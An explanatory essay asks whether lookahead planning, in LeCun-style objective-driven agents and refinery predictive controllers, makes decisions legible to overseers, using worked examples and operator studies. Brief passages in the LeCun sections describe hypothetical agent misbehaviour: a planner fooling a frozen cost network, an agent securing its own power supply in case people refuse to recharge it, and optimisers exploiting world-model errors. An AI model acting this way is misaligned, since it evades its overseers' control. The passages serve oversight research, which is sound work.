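# Does Lookahead Planning Make an AI Agent's Decisions Legible to Human Overseers?

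## What does a planner show that a reactive policy does not?

An agent that uses lookahead planning predicts what each of several actions would lead to, then takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Chess programs work this way, as do many robots and the controllers that run chemical plants. A reactive policy goes straight from sensor readings to an action without predicting outcomes, much as an experienced driver brakes at a red light without picturing a crash. Engineers often combine the two designs in one machine.

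Planners have a reputation for being easier to understand and check than reactive policies, because a planner must produce predictions and comparisons to work, and people can read them. If that is right, planning helps anyone who has to answer for what an agent does, such as a plant operator, a safety engineer, or a user who must approve an action before the agent takes it. These overseers often have to judge a decision before seeing its consequences, so they need something else to judge it by.

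### Policies, world models and plans

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. Planners also have policies in this broad sense, since their calculations end in an action. A reactive policy chooses an action from an observation without explicitly predicting outcomes. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built one from neural networks that turns the state into an action with one pass through each network.

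When a planner makes a decision, it predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and compares them to choose one. To do this, it needs a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika summarize this as "state, action, next state". Engineers can write the world model by hand, as equations of motion or the rules of a game, or train it on data.

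A planner produces a rollout by feeding each predicted state back into the model along with the next action. A rollout is one predicted sequence of states that follows from one sequence of actions, and its horizon is the number of steps it covers. Since prediction has to stop somewhere, many planners score the last state with a value function, a learned estimate of how good a state is. For example, a chess program that looks ten moves ahead still needs some way to score the position at move ten.

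In industry the standard form of planning is model predictive control, or MPC. At each step the controller solves an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \quad s_t \in S$$

Here $s_0$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $f$ the world model, $c$ the cost of being in a state, $H$ the horizon and $S$ the set of states the engineers allow. The controller finds the whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, measures the resulting state, and solves the problem again from there.

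Replanning corrects for the model's mistakes as they show up, but it also makes every step after the first provisional, which is easy to forget when looking at a plan. If an operator sees at noon that the controller is due to open a valve at 12:10, they cannot count on the valve opening then. Other planners do commit to later steps. When Labiosa and Hanna's agent plans, it computes a sequence of a set length and normally executes all of it before deciding again.

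Planners usually use tree search when the choices are discrete, as in board games. They branch over possible actions and replies, score the end points, and pass the scores back to the root. Suppose a program has two moves. After move A, the opponent can steer the game to a position worth +3 or −2 to the program. After move B, the options are 0 and +1. A competent opponent picks whichever is worse for the program, so A is worth −2, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. The principal variation, which is the line of play the search rates best for all sides, is B followed by the reply that leads to 0.

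Chess programs usually display this line, the principal variation, and people naturally read it. But it leaves out the branch containing the reply worth −2, so someone who liked move A because of the +3 won't see the refutation.

Real search trees grow exponentially, so programs prune them. LeCun and Manyika describe how chess and Go programs usually do this. One component scores the possible moves so that the search explores only those that look best, and another evaluates the resulting positions. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the best-known method of this kind, grows the tree through repeated simulations and runs most of them on promising branches. The program records no predicted consequences for a move it never simulates, because it rejected that move reactively, based on a quick score from a network.

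### Two aisles in a warehouse

A warehouse robot has to reach a packing station and can take a short aisle or a long one. Its planner predicts 20 seconds for the short aisle, with a 10% chance of a blockage that adds 60 seconds. The expected time is 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 seconds. The long aisle takes 30 seconds, so the robot takes the short one.

A floor manager who knows that pallets block the short aisle half the time can see that the planner's 10% estimate is wrong. At the correct rate, the short aisle's expected time is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 seconds, so the long aisle is much faster. The manager doesn't need an exact figure. The routes tie when the chance of a blockage is one in six, so anyone confident that blockages are more common than that knows the decision is wrong. Correcting the 10% estimate alone also changes every later decision that depends on it.

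If the robot instead uses a reactive policy, a network trained on thousands of past trips, it outputs "short, 0.8". The 0.8 is the probability with which the policy picks the short aisle, not the chance that the aisle is clear. The manager may still be sure that the robot should go the long way round, but only on the basis of their own estimates of times and blockages. The output contains no such estimates to compare with theirs. The policy might favor the short aisle because its training trips came from a quieter month, or because the network responds to something irrelevant about the lighting, but nobody can tell from the 0.8.

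Engineers can get a little more than this from a reactive policy. Labiosa and Hanna run several networks and use the spread of their outputs as an uncertainty score, which tends to be high in situations unlike the training data. This warning would be useful to a manager, but it contains no information about aisles or pallets.

The planner also lets people disagree with its objective. Someone might accept the 10% estimate and still dislike the choice, because one trip in ten will take 80 seconds and hold up the packing line. A planner that minimised the worst-case time instead of the average would take the long route, because its worst case is 30 seconds rather than 80.

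| What a planner can expose | In the warehouse | What a person can ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted states | At the station after 20 seconds, or stuck behind a pallet | Does the warehouse really behave like that? |
| Alternatives considered | Short aisle, long aisle | Is an obvious option missing, such as waiting for the forklift to leave? |
| Costs or values | 26 seconds against 30 | How close was the call? |
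| Constraints | Walking pace near people | Is a limit absent or too loose? |
| Objective | Lowest expected time | Is this what the warehouse wants? |

A planner can expose all of this only if somebody builds a display for it, and many planners run without one. Some reactive policies are also easy to understand. "If the battery is below 20%, go to the charger" is a reactive rule, and it is easier to follow than almost any planner. The comparison becomes interesting when the reactive policy is a large trained network, as it now usually is for hard tasks.

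### Three tests of legibility

A decision is legible if a person can use what the agent exposes to predict it, explain why the agent chose it, or find an error in it. These are separate tests, but people often conflate them when arguing about planning.

Prediction is the least demanding test. If a robot always takes the short aisle, its overseers can predict its choice perfectly without learning anything about its reasons. The planner's figures also let them predict what the robot would do in circumstances that have not come up yet. For example, it would switch to the long aisle if that route's time dropped to 25 seconds.

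Saying why an agent made a decision requires a faithful explanation, one that names what actually determined the decision. "The short aisle had the lower expected time" is faithful if the robot really chose by comparing the two aisles' expected times. The software around a planner can make such explanations unfaithful. In Labiosa and Hanna's system, a separate policy, trained by trial and error, decides whether the agent should react or plan, and how far ahead. If a screen on such an agent always showed a plan, the plan shown for every reactive step would have been made up after the decision, however sensible it looked.

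An overseer needs knowledge from outside the agent to find an error. The floor manager recognized that the 10% was wrong because the manager knew the aisle. A visitor could read the same display, follow the reasoning fully and still approve a bad decision. So a planner's success on this test depends a good deal on what the overseer already knows.

Roboticists also use "legible" in a narrower sense, for motion that reveals its goal early. An arm reaching for one of two cups might swing wide so that a person nearby can tell right away which cup it is heading for. Legibility in this sense is a property of the movement, so a reactive policy can have it, and a clear display of a planner's costs does not guarantee it.

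### LeCun's case for planning by design

LeCun (2022) makes the most ambitious version of the argument for planners in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that proposes an agent with two ways of acting. In Mode-1, a policy module turns the estimated state of the world directly into an action, without using the world model. In Mode-2, the agent plans. It estimates the current state and proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The agent then revises the sequence to lower the total, carries out the first action or first few, and starts over. LeCun identifies this procedure as model predictive control (MPC). In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal, Dawid and LeCun (2023) write that the key difference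 from classical MPC is that the world model is learned.

The design addresses safety through the cost module, which sums an intrinsic cost and the output of a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers basic drives, such as a robot's need to avoid excessive force or maintain its energy supply. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it acts as a value function. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost stay closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also argues that it is better for engineers to specify an objective than to program behaviour case by case, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change.

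LeCun states the promise more strongly in his talks. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" and adds "By design, not by fine-tuning." It divides the objective into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", which apply to every state along the predicted trajectory. In a Paris talk transcribed in the blog post *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun names large language models as the systems that get their safety from fine-tuning.

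The strongest version of the argument is that overseers can find and change a rule in an objective-driven agent, because the rule is a term in the sum that the agent minimises to choose every planned action. Fine-tuning, by contrast, shapes a network's tendencies by example, and afterwards no one can point to where a rule is stored. If overseers add a very large penalty for any predicted state in which the warehouse robot passes close to a person at speed, the planner counts that penalty against every plan that includes such a state.

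That is a real advantage, but it has limits. A planner can accept a cost if the task is worth enough, whereas a hard constraint, like the set $S$ in the MPC formula, rules a state out. Both apply only to states that the world model predicts. If the model does not predict that a person will step out from behind a shelf, the guardrail adds nothing to the cost of the plan.

It is also an argument about control, and readers have tended to draw a conclusion about legibility from it. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay posted online soon after the paper, does so openly, predicting that interpretability "becomes much easier" because the agent plans explicitly with a model whose only job is prediction. Overseers could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent executes it. A defender in the comments adds that each action has a clear causal explanation,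 namely that the agent predicted a particular low-cost state. According to the essay, though, people must first be able to understand the world model's hidden states.

LeCun has since left Meta and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a company built around the idea. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. AMI Labs describes its future systems as "controllable and safe", with agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". In a report on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, LeCun calls such systems "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he repeated the core of the design, that a model able to predict the world after an action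 can be used for planning. LeCun and the company use almost the same language as in 2024, promising control and safety but not that a person will be able to read the predictions.

### Numbers without names

An objective can be fixed and still be hard to read. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that the 2022 paper offers only a few phrases on how to build the intrinsic cost. Keeping a battery charged is simple to write down as a cost, but it is harder to specify another of LeCun's suggestions, finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to work out how this could be done. Raters would score video frames for whether people nearby seem happy or in pain, and engineers would train a network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it inside the cost module. The frozen network is immutable, as LeCun requires,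 but it is as opaque as the reactive policy that planning was supposed to improve on. Byrnes expects a capable planner to find situations that fool the network into giving good scores.

Even the simple terms may not make an agent predictable. In Byrnes's example, an agent that minimises "hunger" has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it. Anyone can read the term, but it is much harder to work out what a clever planner will do about it.

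A planner also shows its predicted states, but in practice there may be too many to read. The aisle example is unusually simple, with two options and one chance event, all within seconds. *Panel Discussion*, the notes on a 2026 workshop panel with LeCun and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, mentions that one common sampling method for MPC needs thousands of simulations running at once. LeCun's answer on the panel was hierarchical planning, where the top level plans two or three coarse actions and leaves the detail to lower levels. His Harvard slides illustrate this with a trip from New York to Paris, where the top level only has to get to the airport and onto a plane. A person could read a plan that short. But another panellist, Alessandro Lazaric, observed that a high-level plan works only if the lower levels reliably handle whatever happens. An overseer who approves "go to the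 airport" is therefore placing a lot of trust in those lower levels.

The more serious problem is that people may be unable to interpret the numbers. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says world models should predict in an abstract space because nobody can usefully predict every pixel of a video. He wants the model to drop the details it can't predict and keep the rest. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores individual molecules. The comparison works for prediction, but it is misleading about legibility because physicists chose and named those quantities. A trained network produces a latent state, which is a vector of numbers that represents the situation but whose entries have no assigned meaning.

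If the warehouse robot planned over latent states, its display might show one long vector with a cost of 26 and another with a cost of 30. The manager could still predict that the robot will choose the option with the lower cost, and could give that as a limited explanation of the choice. But the manager could not read the 10% figure in the vector, and so could not catch the mistake.

How much of a latent state researchers can decode is an empirical question, and commenters on the *Safety Implications* essay expect very different answers. One sees just another "big old pile of vectors". Another thinks interpretability looks nearly impossible in this design and even worse in the alternatives. A defender of the essay's claim replies that decoding a predicted state should at least be much easier than working out an agent's aims from the inside of a policy network. That seems plausible if the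 world model stays separate from the rest of the agent. But *Safety Implications* also raises the concern that a world model trained together with the rest of the agent could start to learn policies of its own, in which case the component meant to predict would also make some of the decisions.

Search adds another difficulty, which Bengio raised on the panel. If a world model outputs only its best prediction, with no estimate of uncertainty, an optimiser will find plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. The winning plan shown to an overseer is therefore more likely than most to rest on an error that makes the plan look better than it is.

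An agent that can plan won't always do so. Planning is slow, so LeCun's design trains the Mode-1 policy to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 arrives at, until the skill no longer needs the world model. The agent may then choose the same aisle as before, but without producing predicted times for anyone to inspect. Labiosa and Hanna similarly trained their reactive policy on the planner's output, and their agent shifted toward fully reactive control as that policy improved.

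## Do plant operators understand predictive controllers?

Operators at refineries and chemical plants often can't tell why a predictive controller has made a move, and some respond by switching it off. If planning makes decisions legible anywhere, it should do so in these plants. Their engineers write the controller's objective in money and fit its model to measurements from the plant. The model avoids the problem of latent states because the engineers name every quantity in it, whether a flow, a temperature or a valve position. These industries have also used predictive control since around 1980, and trained operators watch over the same equipment every shift.

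### Targets first, then moves

Industrial MPC usually splits planning between two optimisers, a design that Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*. The controller can directly set its manipulated variables, such as the feed rate or the steam flow to a heater. It has to keep its controlled variables, such as the purity of a product, within limits. It can also measure feedforward variables, which are disturbances it cannot affect, such as the outside air temperature.

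The first optimiser decides where the plant should settle. It solves a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear:

$$\min \sum_i c_i\,\Delta u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta y_j = \sum_i k_{ij}\,\Delta u_i, \quad \text{with limits on every } \Delta u_i \text{ and } \Delta y_j$$

Here $\Delta u_i$ is the change in manipulated variable $i$, and $c_i$ is its cost per unit, which is negative if an increase earns money. $\Delta y_j$ is the resulting change in controlled variable $j$. The gain $k_{ij}$ is how much $y_j$ eventually changes if the controller raises $u_i$ by one unit and changes nothing else.

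The second optimiser runs the MPC algorithm. It plans the moves that will reach these targets, balancing speed against smoothness.

Limits on manipulated variables are hard, but limits on controlled variables are usually soft. If no solution satisfies them all, the program drops the least important soft limits and solves again. So when an operator sees the plant exceed a limit, the controller may be following the engineers' priorities rather than malfunctioning.

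### How one limit reverses a move

Suppose a cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has two manipulated variables. Let $F$ be the change in feed rate and $T$ the change in reactor temperature, each limited to 6 units in either direction. Each unit increase in feed rate adds 3 to profit, and each unit increase in temperature adds 2. The load on a compressor changes by $F + T$ and may rise by at most 4. The pressure drop across a column changes by $2F + T$ and may rise by at most 6. The controller maximises $3F + 2T$ within these limits by choosing $F = 2$ and $T = 2$, which adds 10 to profit.

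An operator who distrusts a pressure gauge tightens the second limit from 6 to 3 before the controller moves anything. The most profitable solution is now $F = -1$, $T = 5$, with a profit of 7. The controller was about to raise the feed but now cuts it, even though feed earns more per unit than temperature does.

The move is correct. Because the compressor is at its limit, each extra unit of temperature has to replace a unit of feed. Each swap loses 1 in profit and lowers the pressure drop by 1, so meeting the new limit takes three swaps. Keeping the feed and lowering the temperature ($F = 2$, $T = -1$), as an operator might have expected, earns only 4. Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate the same kind of reversal with a limit on a third controlled variable, and warn that the new move, such as a cut in feed, may be physically undesirable.

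The table of gains is not much help to someone trying to make sense of this. It lists the effect of temperature on pressure drop as +1, so more temperature means more pressure drop. But in the example, the controller raised the temperature because someone tightened the pressure-drop limit. To see how the variables behave while both limits bind, engineers use a procedure called partial pivoting. They take the square block of gains that links the free manipulated variables to the controlled variables at their limits, and invert it:

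$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of the inverse gives the temperature, which rises by 2 for each extra unit of room on the compressor and falls by 1 for each extra unit of room on the pressure drop. The inverse is valid only until another limit starts or stops binding, and then the engineers need a new one.

### What was already on the screen

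A person can do this on paper with two variables. Elnawawi and colleagues use the example of the controller on the cracking unit at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. That controller has 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 controlled ones, so its table of gains has 2,816 cells, many of them zero. Each variable also has a measurement, a target, and upper and lower limits, which makes more than 400 values to follow over time.

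Operators were already having trouble with much smaller controllers two decades earlier. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) carried out a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to notice, work out and decide in a job. They found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support operators in monitoring, diagnosing or controlling MPC. Lecture slides on the case, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, describe the controllers as having 20 to 30 controlled variables and 6 to 8 manipulated ones.

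The slides reproduce one of these pages, for the temperature of a regenerator bed. It lists a current value of 579.3, a predicted steady value of 581.36, and limits of 400 and 600. The coefficient in the objective is −1.00, so the optimiser pushes the temperature up. The page therefore shows a prediction, the constraints and part of the objective, which is most of what a planner is supposed to be able to expose. It also has more than twenty other fields. But an operator could not learn from it why the temperature would settle so far below 600. Presumably another variable, shown on a different page, was at its limit.

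Guerlain and colleagues' redesign, the MPC Elucidator, opens with an overview of all the variables that includes alerts and small trend graphs. It draws each variable as a symbol against two sets of limits, the operator's limits and the engineers' hard limits. The symbol changes when the value nears or passes a limit or when a valve is fully open or shut. It also shows whether the optimiser is pushing the variable up, down or towards a resting value. The slides also list support for "what-if" questions.

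Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation much less complex to operate and help people better understand how it works. Industry never really tested this, though. Industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that plants had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected, and many of the problems it addressed remain in commercial software.

### Correct moves that look wrong

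*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, describes two ways operators go wrong with a controller they don't understand. Some turn it off whenever it does something puzzling, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem in the process. Both can happen even when the controller performs well.

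One example is a paper machine in which steam pressure in two dryer sections controls moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target. If each reading has its own control loop, the first loop brings its reading back to target, but the second reaches its steam pressure limit and its reading stays off. Under model predictive control (MPC), when the second steam pressure reaches its limit, the controller lets the first moisture reading fall below target because this brings the second one closer. Someone used to separate loops may well think the controller has overreacted.

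Each of those loops is a reactive controller that adjusts one input based on the error in one measurement. So in a plant, reactive control is usually easier to understand than MPC, whereas people tend to claim the opposite about AI agents.

Operators can know a simple control loop well enough to work around it, as Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) show in *Plant + Control System + Human*. They spent more than a week observing operations at over five refineries. In one incident they studied, a faulty blower cut a cracking unit's air supply in half. The temperature fell, and the temperature loop would respond by adding hot catalyst, which makes things worse when air is short. The plant's procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature target so that the loop would leave the catalyst alone. This works only because people can predict exactly what the loop will do. Operators probably couldn't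 predict a controller with 108 variables well enough to do the same.

We can't tell from these accounts whether MPC is easier to understand than a large neural network trained to do the same job, because the operators were not supervising such a network.

Ranjan and Kaisare point out in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* (2020) that an unintuitive move can be right, but that after a failure or disturbance it can also be completely inappropriate, and the operator has to override it. Telling these cases apart requires finding an error, which is the hardest of the three tests of legibility and the one with the least data. Ranjan and Kaisare remark that few studies have tried to systematically understand and quantify operators' difficulties with MPC.

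Researchers have proposed studying how operators work with MPC in a simulated plant that has two reactors and a separator. An MPC controller sets temperature targets for simpler loops, and the experimenters introduce faults. Participants use an ordinary control-room interface and see a table of the controller's actions, while the software logs every keystroke and mouse movement. Researchers can add eye trackers or EEG. This setup could measure whether and how quickly people notice a bad move, which reports from working plants rarely do.

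### What uptime figures measure

Without such experiments, people often fall back on uptime, the share of time a controller is running. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006), David Shook of the vendor Matrikon quotes an average of 86% from a survey that Shell reported and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Both figures come from a trade article of spring 2002, so they describe plants of more than twenty years ago. The Norwegian oil company Statoil aimed higher in a 2012 lecture, which listed operator training as a step in its MPC projects, followed by normal operation with the controller in service at least 99% of the time.

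Shook also estimates, without giving a source, that 25% of MPC applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that plants that do not maintain their models regularly turn off about 65% of advanced control projects in the second and third years. This figure is not independent of Shook's estimates, which add up to 65%, because Shook's article is one of its three sources. The other two sources are a consultancy's report and a private communication.

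Even good uptime figures would be weak evidence that operators understand a controller, because it can be on and do almost nothing. Howard Boder, a consultant, describes such a case in *Switching off*. A refinery asked him to look at a cracking unit's optimiser, which had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually tightened, or "clamped", most of the limits on the controllers below it, until the optimiser had no room to improve anything. Boder has seen this problem more often than any other with such controllers. A clamped controller still counts towards uptime until somebody switches it off.

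Switching the controller off is sometimes the right decision. Krebsbach and Musliner report that advanced control was all-or-nothing in the refineries they knew, so operators typically turned it off when something went badly wrong. By then the controller had been running the plant close to its limits for profit, which left little margin for recovery. The operators may also be out of practice. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012) says operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move things by hand.

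Boder and Shook both list reasons why controllers end up off, and only some of them have to do with understanding:

| Why the controller is off | Example | Would a readable plan help? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators don't follow a correct move | The paper dryer | Yes, if it shows which input has reached its limit |
| Somebody clamped limits and left them | Boder's cracking unit | Yes, if it shows which limits bind |
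| The controller lacks a constraint | Operators watch a variable that is not in the model | Partly, since they must notice what is missing |
| The model is out of date | Deposits build up in a heat exchanger | Partly, since predictions drift away from measurements |
| The plant is in an abnormal state | A blower fails | Not much |
| Nobody maintains it | The engineers who installed it have moved on | No |
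| The operator likes manual control | Boder compares drivers who dislike cruise control | No |

Shook considers organisational causes more critical than technical ones. This fits what Forbes and colleagues report from Saudi Aramco, which runs over 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities. Controller use is clearly better where operators attend basic MPC training and communicate well with engineers. This suggests that understanding matters, but facilities that train their operators probably also maintain their models better, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the training.

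### Would a better display be enough?

A defender of planning could reply that the controller contains the reasons for its moves, but vendors have displayed them badly. Decent evidence supports this. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values and highlighting the limits that keep a variable off target. In the dryer example, this might be all an operator needs.

Elnawawi and colleagues tried something similar on two real incidents at Burnaby. Their main tool is a chart with a row for each variable and a column for each moment. The colour of each cell shows whether the variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, or dropped because the program could not satisfy every limit.

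In the first incident, the controller suddenly cut the feed. They used the chart to set aside every variable whose status had not changed, which reduced 108 candidates to about 30. From the gains and trends of these, they worked out that the controller had been raising the steam flow to a downstream column for hours to keep the column's temperature and product composition within limits. The extra steam caused a surge in the pressure drop across the column, and the controller cut the feed to reduce it. Plant engineers thought the original cause was probably a lighter crude oil.

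In the second incident, the temperature target at the outlet of the unit's reaction chamber kept dropping over about 14 hours, which looked erratic. The controller was lowering the target to keep a pressure difference in the unit above a safety limit, because otherwise hydrocarbons could flow backwards and explode. The variable it would normally have adjusted to do this had reached its own limit. The remaining options were the outlet temperature and the feed rate, and the costs in the linear program made temperature the next choice.

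Both explanations come from data that the controller already had, and Elnawawi and colleagues say that their method isolates the key variables in a few minutes. This partly supports the defender's reply, but the researchers were working backwards from known incidents, and they needed process knowledge and conversations with plant engineers to complete the explanations. They collected informal feedback from engineers but ran no formal usability study. The chart also covers only the first optimiser, so it does not show how fast the controller moves or in what order.

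Even a perfect display of the plan would not reveal some errors. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes an estimate of a stream's ethane content at the Burnaby refinery, which the software corrects using readings from a gas chromatograph. When the chromatograph goes offline, an operator has to remove the correction by hand. If the operator forgets, the controller keeps using the wrong estimate and may adjust other variables to fix a problem that does not exist, though its plan would look sensible. The refinery told Elnawawi that instrument faults and wrongly clamped limits cause trouble more often than model errors do.

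A display also can't remove the interactions between variables. In the two-variable example, a screen could highlight both binding limits, but the operator would still have to work out why satisfying them meant cutting the feed. At a real plant, ten or more limits may bind at once. Researchers are working on software to do this reasoning for the operator. For example, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan propose an explainable-AI method in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology* (2024).

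Engineers can also make the planner simpler. Forbes and colleagues note that splitting one large controller into several small ones makes each easier to judge, though only a single controller can optimise the whole process. Many practitioners also restrict each model to three numbers: how far a variable will move, how long before it starts, and how quickly it gets there. This makes the predictions a little worse, but someone who isn't a control expert can judge whether the numbers are plausible. In both cases engineers give up some performance for legibility, which suggests that the display is not the only problem.

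The objective is harder to simplify. In one of Forbes and colleagues' examples, a single weight penalises movement of the input. They had to increase it tenfold at a time, from 0.1 to 1,000, to get visibly different behaviour. Anyone can read the weight on a screen, but even experts find the right value largely by trial and error.

Operators may also rely too heavily on better displays and automatic explanations. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested a decision-support system, though not an MPC display, in a simulated control room. It improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but their awareness of the situation could decline as they came to depend on its guidance. Much of the work on MPC displays aims to build operators' trust so that they leave the controller on. A display could do that without helping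 them notice when the controller is wrong.

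## Can a single predictive-control decision be explained correctly?

A greenhouse is at 22°C, three degrees below its limit of 25°C, and the controller turns on the cooling. Strong sun is coming, and the controller predicts that without cooling the temperature will reach 28°C in three steps. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) use this case in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* to show why predictive control is hard to explain. The controller is acting to prevent a breach that hasn't happened and, if the cooling works, never will. Someone watching the thermometer would see the temperature stay within the limit and may well conclude that the cooling was unnecessary.

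Refinery operators face dozens of interacting limits. Here there is only one, so this ought to be an easy decision to explain.

The standard tools for explaining machine-learning models, LIME and SHAP, score the inputs to a decision. LIME varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to how the output responds. SHAP divides the output among the inputs according to how much each one shifts it, averaged over combinations of the others. If the inputs are current sensor readings, neither tool's explanation can include the 28°C. When the greenhouse controller turns on the heating early one cold morning, LIME's explanation is that it is cold inside and outside. That is true, but it would also be true on a morning when the controller left the heating off because the sun was about to come up.

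This depends partly on which inputs engineers include. If the sunshine forecast is one of them, SHAP can give it a high score. But the 25°C limit is half the reason for the decision, and a method that works by varying the inputs assigns it no importance because it is the same at every decision.

Input scores make more sense when the current state determines nearly all of a controller's decision. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation and LLM Agent-Supported Interface* (2026) applies them to a pendulum controller and uses a language model to summarise the result. According to the summary, the controller responds mainly to how fast the pendulum is swinging and much less to its angle.

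### What a multiplier tells an operator

A planner's own calculations offer a better starting point. Let $u$ be the amount of cooling, where each unit lowers the predicted peak by 1°C and the total cost is $u^2$:

$$\min_u \; u^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 28 - u \le 25$$

Without the limit, the controller would not cool at all. With it, the controller needs at least 3 units, so $u = 3$ and the cost is 9. To find out how much the limit matters, attach a price $\lambda$ to each degree above it:

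$$L(u, \lambda) = u^2 + \lambda\,(28 - u - 25)$$

At the best $u$, the derivative $2u - \lambda$ is zero, so the constraint's multiplier, or shadow price, is $\lambda = 6$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains geometrically why such a multiplier exists. At the best solution, no small move along the constraint lowers the cost, so the constraint must exactly offset the cost's slope.

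The multiplier is the rate at which the cost falls as the limit rises:

| Limit | Cooling | Cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 25°C | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 26°C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 28°C or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A multiplier is accurate only for small changes. Raising the limit by a whole degree saves 5 rather than 6, because the saving per degree shrinks as the limit rises.

An operator can see from the multiplier of 6 that the temperature limit is causing the cooling, and that relaxing it would improve the controller's objective enough to justify asking whether the plants could tolerate 25.5°C. A real controller applies the limit separately at each predicted step, with a multiplier for each, so a display could also show when the temperature is predicted to reach the limit. But the multiplier is no evidence that the forecast is right. If the forecast missed approaching clouds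 that would have kept the peak at 24°C anyway, the controller would still report 6.

Commercial refinery controllers already report shadow prices. In *Explainable LP-MPC*, Siang and O'Connor (2025) use them to work out which input is holding which limit. In the cracking unit from the refinery example, feed earns 3 per unit, temperature earns 2, and both the compressor and the pressure drop are at their limits. Raising the pressure-drop limit by one unit lets the controller raise the feed by 1 but makes it lower the temperature by 1. The gain is 3 − 2 = 1, which is the shadow price. Siang and O'Connor keep the two parts separate. The 3 comes from the feed, so they pair the feed with the pressure drop. For the compressor, the parts are −3 from feed and +4 from temperature, so they pair it with temperature. If an operator tightens the pressure-drop limit and sees the feed fall, the pairing explains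 that the controller is using feed to hold the pressure drop at its limit.

When two limits compete for the same input, an algorithm picks the best overall match. Siang and O'Connor tried this on controllers with up to 65 inputs and 65 outputs, and chose the scaling rule whose pairings most consistently made engineering sense. They acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for a correct pairing. A change in costs can also change the pairings without changing the optimum, so an operator may get a new explanation for the same decision.

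The pairings may be more useful for spotting unusual behavior. Over 200 days, each of a controller's 30 inputs spent more than 99% of the time in its three most common states. An input that pairs with an unfamiliar limit is therefore worth checking, whether or not the pairing is "correct".

### Removing something and solving again

A more direct test is to change the problem and solve it again. If the engineers remove the 25°C limit, the cooling drops from 3 to 0, so the limit caused the cooling. If they instead remove the cooling, the temperature exceeds the limit.

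These tests measure different things. Suppose the greenhouse also has vents that could keep it cool enough at a slightly higher cost. If the engineers remove the cooling and hold everything else fixed, the temperature reaches 28°C and the cooling looks indispensable. If they let the controller plan again without cooling, it opens the vents and the temperature stays within the limit. The controller had to use one or the other, and it chose cooling because it cost less.

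In well-behaved problems, multipliers and re-solving agree. *Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control* (2020) treats multipliers as counterfactuals on this basis, since they measure how hard each constraint is to satisfy. But it assumes the problem is convex, which roughly means that the cost has a single valley and the permitted region has no dents, holes or gaps.

Explanations can go wrong even in convex problems. Suppose a humidity limit also requires exactly 3 units of cooling. The two multipliers must then add up to 6, but any split is valid, so the solver might report 6 and 0 or 0 and 6. Re-solving without one of the limits doesn't help much, because the other still requires 3 units. Removing the limits one at a time would therefore suggest that neither caused the decision. *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the documentation for the commercial solver MOSEK, warns that the textbook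 method the solver implements "may produce misleading results". Naagarajan and colleagues report non-unique multipliers in 1–2% of convex scenarios.

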